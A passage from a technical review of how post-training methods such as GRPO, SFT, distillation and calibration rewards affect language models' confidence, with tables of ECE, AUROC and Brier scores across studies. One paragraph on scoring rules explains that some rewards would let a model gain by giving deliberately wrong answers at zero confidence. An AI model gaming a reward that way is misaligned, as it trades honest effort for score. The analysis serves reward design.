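$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

The model earns more reward by stating high confidence in responses that score above average and low confidence in those that score below. But the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so the model always earns the most by stating 0 or 1, unlike under a proper scoring rule.

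Consistent with this limitation, both corrections lowered ECE, but neither raised AUROC much above the starting model's 0.551. They mainly reduced overconfidence and did little to make the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### What GRPO does to confidence

RLVR needs no reward model, so it avoids that bias, but it can still make a model overconfident. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports a GRPO run on Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, with its long-reasoning mode switched off. The model trained on DeepScaler, a set of math problems, for about 120 steps. Its average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

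Rising accuracy can lower ECE even while a model becomes more confident in its wrong answers. The study therefore also reports positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{PCE} = \sum_{b\,:\,\text{conf}_b > \text{acc}_b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)$$

The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| | Token probabilities, before | Token probabilities, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
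|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362 with token probabilities but fell with stated confidence, while ECE fell with both. The same run can therefore be read as showing that GRPO helped or harmed calibration, depending on the metric and readout. AUROC fell with both readouts, which is more consistent evidence that GRPO made confidence less informative.

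The exact error values need caution because several reported PCE values exceed ECE. The formula makes this impossible, since PCE adds up only some of the terms in ECE. The study may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by the number of all answers. If so, the answers in those bins became more overconfident on average, even though the error over all answers fell.

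The confidence curve doesn't match the table either. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the trained model was 42.5% accurate. With a mean confidence of 0.98, its ECE would be at least 0.555, but the study reports 0.370. The curve and the table must use different confidences or different answers.

Wang and colleagues trained the base models Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B with GRPO, and discrimination also fell as accuracy rose. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of a response's tokens and computed AUROC among responses to the same question. On the 2025 AIME, AUROC ended at 0.63 for the 1.5B model and 0.54, barely above chance, for the 7B model.

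GRPO can widen the average gap between correct and wrong responses without ranking them better because of how it weights pairs of responses. Let ℓ_i be the average log-probability per token of response i, R_i its reward, and R̄ the mean reward of the G responses in its group. Leaving aside the limits on step size, GRPO moves the model in the direction on the left, which equals the sum over pairs on the right:

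$$\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla \ell_i \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)(\nabla \ell_i-\nabla \ell_j)$$

A pair of responses with the same reward contributes nothing. Every pair with one correct and one wrong response gets equal weight, even if the correct response already has a much higher probability.

Suppose the correct response leads the wrong one by 0.2 in one pair and 0.1 in another. If training changes these leads to 0.9 and −0.1, the average lead rises from 0.15 to 0.40, but the share of correctly ordered pairs falls from 100% to 50%.

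This shows only that GRPO can fail to preserve the ranking. Wang and colleagues strengthened the evidence by changing the weights to emphasize pairs in the wrong order. With this change and a filter for unreliable training examples, the 7B model's AUROC on the 2025 AIME was 0.79 instead of 0.54, with similar accuracy. The filter alone did not improve AUROC.

Details of the training algorithm can also affect calibration. Standard GRPO divides each response's advantage, its reward minus the group average, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) isolated the effect of this division in Qwen3-4B, which was trained to state the probability that altering a given gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. This is a proper score, so honest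 probabilities should earn the most.

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |
| RLOO (a related algorithm without the division) | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |

A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose an outcome happens 70% of the time, and half of the model's responses state 0.7 and half state 0.9. The reward for stating 0.9 is 0.25 higher than for stating 0.7 if the outcome happens, and 1.10 lower if it doesn't. On average it is 0.15 lower, so training should favor 0.7.

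After the division, a prediction of 0.9 has an advantage of +1 when the outcome happens and −1 when it doesn't, so the heavy penalty for overconfidence counts no more than the small gain. Because the outcome happens 70% of the time, the average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4, and training favors the wrong prediction. In a simulation with known frequencies, Bereket and Leskovec found that standard GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest or highest available probability.

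Wang and colleagues left out the division, so it cannot explain their results. Their reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, so accurate confidence did not increase it.

### SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation compared

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three models from the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, using the same collection of mathematics problems:

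- **SFT** used correct solutions written by a stronger 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.
- **Reinforcement learning** used GRPO, with a reward for correct final answers.
- **On-policy distillation** had the model write its own solutions and trained it to match the stronger model's probabilities for each token.

This design uses the same starting model and problems for every method, but SFT and distillation used a stronger model as a teacher, while reinforcement learning did not.

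The experiment measured confidence as the concentration of next-token probabilities, using the average of −log p over the k most likely tokens. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a confidence of 1.20, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69. These numbers are not probabilities of being correct, so the experiment can test how well confidence ranks problems or answers, but not whether it matches how often answers are correct.

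The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The first row shows how well confidence before any reasoning separated problems the model later solved from those it did not, counting a problem as solved if the majority vote over the model's sampled answers was correct. The other rows give the accuracy of three ways to choose a final answer from many complete solutions.

| | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
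|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before reasoning | 0.594 | 0.526 | 0.320 | 0.644 |
| Majority vote | 46.2% | 59.8% | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| Majority vote among the most confident 10% | 46.4% | 54.4% | 62.8% | 53.5% |
| Single most confident solution | 42.3% | 47.2% | 56.9% | 53.2% |

Before reasoning, distillation gave the most useful confidence and reinforcement learning the least. But reinforcement learning's AUROC of 0.320 is far below the chance level of 0.5, which means confidence tended to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Confidence therefore still carried information about correctness, and reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.680, higher than distillation's. A user would need problems with known answers to discover that the ranking was reversed.

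After reasoning, confidence was most useful in the reinforcement learning model. Voting among its most confident solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but the same filter lowered accuracy after SFT and distillation. More than half of the average gain came from the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. That competition has only 30 problems, so the gain there is between three and four problems.

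Li and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could identify solutions to abandon partway through. Cutting the token budget to 30% by abandoning these solutions raised the SFT model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 18.8% to 26.9%, and the distilled model's from 20.8% to 26.5%. The reinforcement learning model improved less, from 21.6% to 22.9%, although it reached 25.1% with a 50% budget.

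How well confidence distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones changed over the course of a solution. After SFT, correct solutions had higher confidence almost throughout. After reinforcement learning, confidence was nearly the same for both at first and diverged once the model had committed to an approach. After distillation, confidence was informative early on, but wrong solutions later had higher confidence than correct ones.

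Based on this pattern, Li and colleagues measured confidence over only the last 40% of each solution. Voting among the most confident 5% of solutions then raised the reinforcement learning model's accuracy to 63.5%. They chose the cutoffs using the 2024 AIME, one of the four benchmarks, but overfitting to it does not explain the gain, because accuracy on that benchmark was lower than with the simpler filter.

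### Why results for reinforcement learning differ

The studies describe different changes as better or worse calibration. The table sets out what each one measured.

| Study | Starting model | Readout | Change after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B after SFT | Token and answer probabilities | No significant rise in ECE |
| Leng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B after SFT | Stated confidence | ECE rose when training prompts requested confidence |
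| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, post-trained | Token probabilities | ECE and AUROC fell, PCE rose |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | Qwen3-8B, post-trained | Stated confidence | ECE, PCE and AUROC fell |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math, base | Average log-probability of a response | AUROC within each question fell |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Concentration of next-token probabilities | Worse ranking before reasoning, better selection after it |

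Changes in accuracy explain much of the disagreement about ECE. An initially overconfident model's ECE falls when its accuracy rises faster than its confidence, even if its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A well-calibrated base model has no excess confidence to reduce, so the same rise in confidence can only worsen its calibration.

Wang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues'. Both studied how confidence ranks complete solutions to the same problem after GRPO, but Wang and colleagues found that the ranking got worse, while Li and colleagues found that it became more useful. Wang and colleagues' AUROC compares every correct solution with every wrong one, while Li and colleagues' filter depends only on which solutions reach the top tenth. A model could therefore get worse at ranking solutions overall and still put more correct ones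 at the top. The studies also used different starting models and confidence readouts, and neither varied these separately.

### Carrying a confidence estimator to a later checkpoint

A method that measures a model's confidence well at one point in training may fail later if training keeps changing what the model knows. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using pretraining checkpoints of two open models, Olmo 3 and Marin. Their results do not cover SFT or reinforcement learning.

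The researchers used LoRA to train estimators that rate the model's confidence in an answer from 0 to 9. For Olmo 3, they trained the estimators on checkpoints 10%, 20% and 30% of the way through pretraining and tested them on checkpoints between 40% and 100%. For comparison, they also trained estimators on the later checkpoints. A third method, which needed no training, added up the probabilities of the model's most likely answers that had the same meaning. This sum is close to sampled confidence.

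A high AUROC over the full question set can be misleading, because a model tends to get the same easy questions right at every checkpoint. The researchers therefore also built contrast sets of questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. An estimator that only detects easy questions fails on these sets. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA.

| Method | Olmo 3 7B, all questions | Olmo 3 7B, contrast set | Olmo 3 32B, all questions | Olmo 3 32B, contrast set |
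|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's meaning | 0.884 | 0.733 | 0.903 | 0.808 |
| Estimator trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.860 | 0.688 |
| Estimator trained on later checkpoints | 0.890 | 0.795 | 0.898 | 0.827 |

For the 7B model, all three methods performed almost equally well on the full set, but training on the later checkpoints was clearly better on the contrast set. For the 32B model, the estimator from earlier checkpoints did worse on the contrast set than the 0.712 scored by a rule that always gave later checkpoints more confidence.

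Reusing the confidences of an earlier checkpoint of the 7B model, without using the later checkpoint or its answers, gave an AUROC of 0.839 on all questions. On the contrast set it gave exactly 0.5. Most of the apparent success on the full set therefore did not require tracking what the model had learned.

Estimators transferred much better to later checkpoints than to earlier ones. One trained at 10% of pretraining had an AUROC of 0.870 on the final 7B checkpoint, close to the 0.885 of an estimator trained on that checkpoint. An estimator trained on the final checkpoint had an AUROC of only 0.671 on the 10% checkpoint. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues suggest that internal features present early in training tend to persist, while an estimator trained late can rely on features that did not exist earlier.

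They also trained a single estimator on two checkpoints, with true labels for one and random labels for the other. It still worked on the first checkpoint but usually failed on the second. An estimator that works well at one checkpoint therefore may not work at another.

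## Experiments on confidence that models state in words

Post-training usually makes a model's answer probabilities overconfident. Whether stated confidence compensates for this depends on the model, the wording of the request and, most of all, whether developers trained the model to state calibrated confidence.

### Teaching GPT-3 to state probabilities

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were apparently the first to get a language model to state calibrated probabilities for its own answers. They collected answers from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, to about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly addition and subtraction. They then used SFT to train it to state a confidence after each answer, with its accuracy on that type of question as the target. For example, if GPT-3 got 30% of three-digit subtractions right, the target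 was 30% for every three-digit subtraction, whether or not that answer was correct.

They tested the trained model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions but 65% on the questions with several answers, so a model that had learned only an average confidence in training would state far too little confidence on the latter. The table gives Brier scores.

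| Readout | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after SFT | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Answer probability, no SFT | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after SFT | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| One fixed confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence did best on questions with several correct answers. Answer probability is at a disadvantage there because a model that spreads its probability over many correct primes gives each one a low probability. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did no better than assigning the same confidence to every question, so the ability to state confidence accurately transferred only partly.

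### Asking post-trained models

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence without first training them to do so. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and on all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. For comparison, they measured a form of sampled confidence, which they call the model's conditional probability, by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that gave the most common one.

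The basic prompt asked the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. Another prompt asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable guess. Other versions asked for the probability in a second message, added a chain of thought, or offered phrases such as "Almost certain" in place of numbers. Each cell below gives three ECE values, in this order: sampled confidence, stated confidence with one guess, and stated confidence with four guesses.

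| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

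Tian and colleagues found that using stated confidence often cut calibration error in half. On SciQ, however, asking the two GPT models for one guess lowered the error by less than 10%, while asking for four guesses lowered it by about three-quarters. They took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident once they consider alternatives.

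Other changes to the prompt mattered just as much. When GPT-3.5 gave its answer first and its probability in a second message, its ECE rose on all three question sets, including from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA and from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ. Chain-of-thought prompting did not improve calibration, and confidence stated in phrases was about as well calibrated as confidence stated in numbers.

For the Claude models, the comparison may be biased in favor of stated confidence. The researchers sampled from these models with a setting that drops unlikely tokens, so repeated answers agree more often and sampled confidence looks more overconfident.

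Tian and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B and found that the chat version's probabilities were generally worse calibrated, as OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. But they measured stated confidence only in the chat version and compared it with probabilities estimated from that version's own samples. The experiment therefore shows that a post-trained model's stated confidence can be better calibrated than its sampled probabilities, but not that it is as well calibrated as the base model.

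Even that weaker claim holds only partly for Llama-2-70B-Chat. One-guess confidence was closer to the model's accuracy on average, with a lower ECE on all three sets, but it separated right answers from wrong ones less well. On TriviaQA, its Brier score after temperature scaling was worse, at 0.186 against 0.156 for sampled confidence. It was also less useful for choosing which questions the model should skip.

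In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested a similar set of models on questions about arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and accuracy was much lower. They suspect that models imitate the way people talk about confidence. Leng and colleagues documented reward models that favor confident wording, which could add to the effect. Matta and colleagues later found that a newer reasoning model's stated confidence was also concentrated near certainty.

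The two studies are compatible because they addressed different questions. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence beats another readout on factual questions, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it is good enough to rely on. Better prompts also reduced calibration error in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, but wrong answers remained hard to spot. In one comparison, prompting gave an AUROC of 0.522 and methods that used the model's internal probabilities gave 0.605, so neither was far above chance.

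### Stated confidence in newer models

Models have since improved a good deal. For *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100. A human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

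The benchmark's main measure is the Brier score, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model with accuracy a that always states a as its confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores a(1 − a) on average. If it is right half the time, it scores 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 from random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25%, even though the model is more accurate. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, but random guessing is a misleading baseline for this reason. The last column of the table therefore gives the score each model would get by always stating its own accuracy.

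| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
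| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The volunteer did best by this comparison, though one person is a weak human baseline. Varying the confidence from question to question improved the volunteer's score by 0.103, compared with 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose good score came more from its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the random guesser but clearly better than it would have with a constant confidence, so its confidence was informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same as it would have with a constant confidence.

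GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but the difference between standard and high effort is within the variation between runs. The larger model of a generation did better among the Claude and Gemini models, but GPT-5 Mini (0.131) and Nano (0.133) both beat the full GPT-5 at low effort. These two results contradict the conclusion by ffrench-Constant and colleagues that the larger model always does better.

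They warn that newer models are not always better calibrated, and cite Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. That model belongs to a cheaper tier than the older Gemini models in the test, so the example doesn't separate the effect of size from that of generation. Within one tier, newer models improved. Claude Opus went from 0.191 to 0.149 to 0.103 over three versions, and Gemini Pro went from 0.213 to 0.103 over two.

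Studies from late 2026 cover more recent models, and their figures vary widely with the task. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. The last column gives the share of all answers that were wrong despite a stated confidence of 80% or more.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
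| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

The Claude models were underconfident, which would have been unusual in 2023. Overconfidence persists elsewhere. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for answers with tools. When the evidence was not buried, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence on all 123 questions, with a mean of 98.5%, but answered only 82.9% correctly. Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. It was right 94.8% of the time when it stated 90% or more and 65% of the time when it stated 80% to 89%. Its ECE, calculated from the four reported bins, is about 0.05, compared with 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

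In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had the harder task of identifying which of several answers a seventeen-year-old had written. Their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether any single judgment was correct. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, about zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mean confidence ranged from 62% to 88% across models, but each model's confidence varied little from question to question.

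The largest error comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each before trying. For the 87 conjectures that remained after exclusions, the mean stated probability was 0.617, but the model settled nine (10.3%), which gives an ECE of 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, so the model tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 0.75 or above and five of the other 70.

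The request may have inflated the model's stated probabilities. A model that could find only 30 conjectures with even odds would have had to overstate its odds on the others to complete the list, and nearly half of the 87 had probabilities between 0.50 and 0.59. The need to complete the list cannot explain the overconfidence at the top of the range, where the model settled only three of the nine conjectures it had given probabilities of 0.80 or more.

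### A reward that favors the true probability

Developers can also train for stated confidence directly, as Damani and colleagues do with their reward of correctness minus squared error. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states q. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and −q² if it is wrong, so on average the model earns

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq-q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2$$

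The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best to state the true probability. It then earns p² on average, which rises with p, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

The reward for correctness is essential because squared error alone would favor deliberately wrong answers. Without that reward, an answer with probability p of being correct scores at best −p(1 − p) on average. That is −0.21 for the answer with a 70% chance, but zero for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

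Replacing squared error with log loss brings this problem back. With equal weights on correctness and the log term, the best average reward is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so it beats any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Giving correctness more weight narrows this range but can't eliminate it, because the slope of the log term grows without bound as p approaches zero. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score avoids the problem if correctness carries enough weight.

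Squared error still changes the incentive to be accurate. Raising the probability of a correct answer, p, from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. Under ordinary RLVR, both changes add 0.10. The new reward therefore gives the model less incentive to improve on hard questions. A model that always states 0% gets zero reward whether it is right or wrong. The derivation assumes that training follows the average reward, but Bereket and Leskovec showed that standard GRPO does not quite do this.

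### Results of training for stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), using a version of GRPO. The training data were 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two different paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA and six other question sets. Two rows measure the RLVR model's confidence in other ways, one by the probability of its answer tokens and the other by a separate classifier trained to judge its solutions.

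| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

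RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The RLVR model's calibration error of 0.37 equals its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC is at chance. Both results would be expected from a model that states near-certainty every time.

The base model's stated confidence was even more poorly calibrated. Base models' answer probabilities are usually well calibrated, but this model had not learned to state such probabilities as numbers. Post-training therefore had no good calibration of stated confidence to destroy, and a method like RLCR builds a new skill.

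The HotpotQA result probably overstates how general that skill is. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so a model could learn to lower its confidence whenever evidence was missing from the prompt. On the other question sets, the ECE was 0.21, half that of the untrained model but still large. The confidence assigned to incompatible answers on those sets still summed to more than 1, though the excess was smaller than after RLVR. In a separate run on mathematics, the ECE was 0.10 after RLCR, compared with 0.26 after RLVR.

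RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number. The analysis helped less than the reward. Adding it to the RLVR model lowered the HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing it from the RLCR model raised the error from 0.03 to 0.09.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish a model's confidence before reasoning, when it has seen only the question, from its confidence after it has an answer. They train both with squared error, but the target for the early confidence is the share of sampled answers to the question that are correct, and the target for the late confidence is whether this particular answer is correct. Averaging over samples mainly removes noise from the early target, since the best early confidence would be the same if the target were the correctness of a single sampled answer. The choice of target matters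 more for the late confidence, because a target shared by right and wrong answers would teach the model to ignore what it had just written.

They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared several designs under the same conditions.

| | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
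| Confidence before reasoning only | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Confidence after reasoning only (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER, late confidence | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER clearly helped the smaller model, but in the larger one RLCR did about as well. A low ECE does not show that a model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. The 30B model with only an early number had an ECE of 0.023, but its confidence was almost useless for this purpose. Finlay and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run on the same problems they report here, which makes all the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

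Results on other subjects don't have that problem. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's ECE was 0.093, compared with 0.609 after RLVR. On TriviaQA, it was 0.082, compared with 0.317. On SimpleQA, where the model answered only 5% of questions correctly, its ECE was still 0.296. Swapping the two targets increased the error on all three sets at both model sizes.

### Confidence values that hardly vary

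Rewarding a model for well-calibrated confidence does little if the model never states the values that would earn the reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled stated confidence from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong.

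Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model samples. Let π_i be the probability that the model states value i, u_i the average reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all values. If η_i is the raw score that determines π_i, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

The push toward a value is therefore proportional to how often the model already states it. For example, a model might state either 0.95 or 0.30 on a type of question where 30% of its answers are right. If it states each value half the time, the slope toward 0.30 is about 0.106. If it states 0.30 only 1% of the time, the slope is about 0.004, which is 25 times smaller even though the model needs more correction.

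When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but the number of different confidence values it stated per question stayed low and AUROC on the training data did not rise. The model had mostly replaced one set of frequently stated values with another. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks than on the easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, average AUROC over eight mathematics test sets rose from 0.72 before RLCR to 0.82 after it.

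To fix this, they add a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set the target confidence for each answer to the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 that were correct and the answer's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). The targets for a question therefore still average to its true success rate. They train on equal numbers of examples at every target value, and they use wrong answers only to teach confidence, so the model doesn't learn to imitate bad reasoning.

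| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Other subjects, ECE | Other subjects, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| SFT on confidence only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| SFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The same SFT stage also improved average ECE and AUROC for four other reinforcement learning methods. Used alone, it improved ECE but lowered AUROC on subjects outside the training data.

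Finlay and colleagues had a related problem when they trained both of CALIBER's confidence numbers together from the start. The early number collapsed to a few values and never recovered, so they first trained it alone.

### Rewarding agreement instead of a number

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, doubt that a stated number is the right thing to train. In a Llama model trained with RLCR, they found that responses giving the same answer often stated quite different confidence. Their alternative trains the answers themselves, so that agreement between samples becomes a sign of correctness. For each response, let z be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and let s be the share of the other sampled responses that give the same answer. On top of the usual reward for correctness, the response earns a multiple λ of

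$$z\,s + (1-z)(1-s)$$

The reward is higher for correct responses that agree with the others and for wrong responses that disagree with them. After training, the researchers compute confidence from about eight samples as exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the distribution over different answers. A 90/10 split between two answers gives a confidence of 0.72, which is lower than the 0.9 share of samples that give the more common answer.

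The table averages results over four sets of factual questions and gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Training and readout | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, agreement | 0.173 / 0.747 | 0.259 / 0.788 | 0.201 / 0.743 |
| RLVR, agreement | 0.186 / 0.767 | 0.258 / 0.782 | 0.206 / 0.748 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.163 / 0.702 | 0.199 / 0.703 | 0.184 / 0.675 |
| Agreement reward, agreement | 0.108 / 0.834 | 0.111 / 0.868 | 0.130 / 0.805 |

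The agreement reward beat RLCR in all three models, but the two methods also measure confidence differently, and measuring agreement requires several responses instead of the one needed for a stated number. The comparison with RLVR is fairer because confidence is measured the same way, and the gain is still large.

The method's accuracy on the training task ended slightly below RLVR's in all three models. In Llama, for example, it was 27.0%, compared with 30.8% for RLVR. This may be partly because Yu and colleagues increase λ during training until it exceeds the weight on correctness. After that, when only one response in eight to a hard question is right, that response receives a lower reward than a wrong answer that no other response repeats.

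### Retained credence or learned report

A model's stated confidence could be well calibrated for either of two reasons. The model might draw on the same graded information that makes a base model's answer probabilities calibrated, which would mean that post-training left the credence in place and only made the answer probabilities a worse measure of it. Or the model might have learned separately which kinds of question and answer tend to be wrong, as an outside examiner could. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate numbers equally in both cases, so it doesn't ensure that the model is describing its own expected behavior, which is how Pres and colleagues describe calibration.

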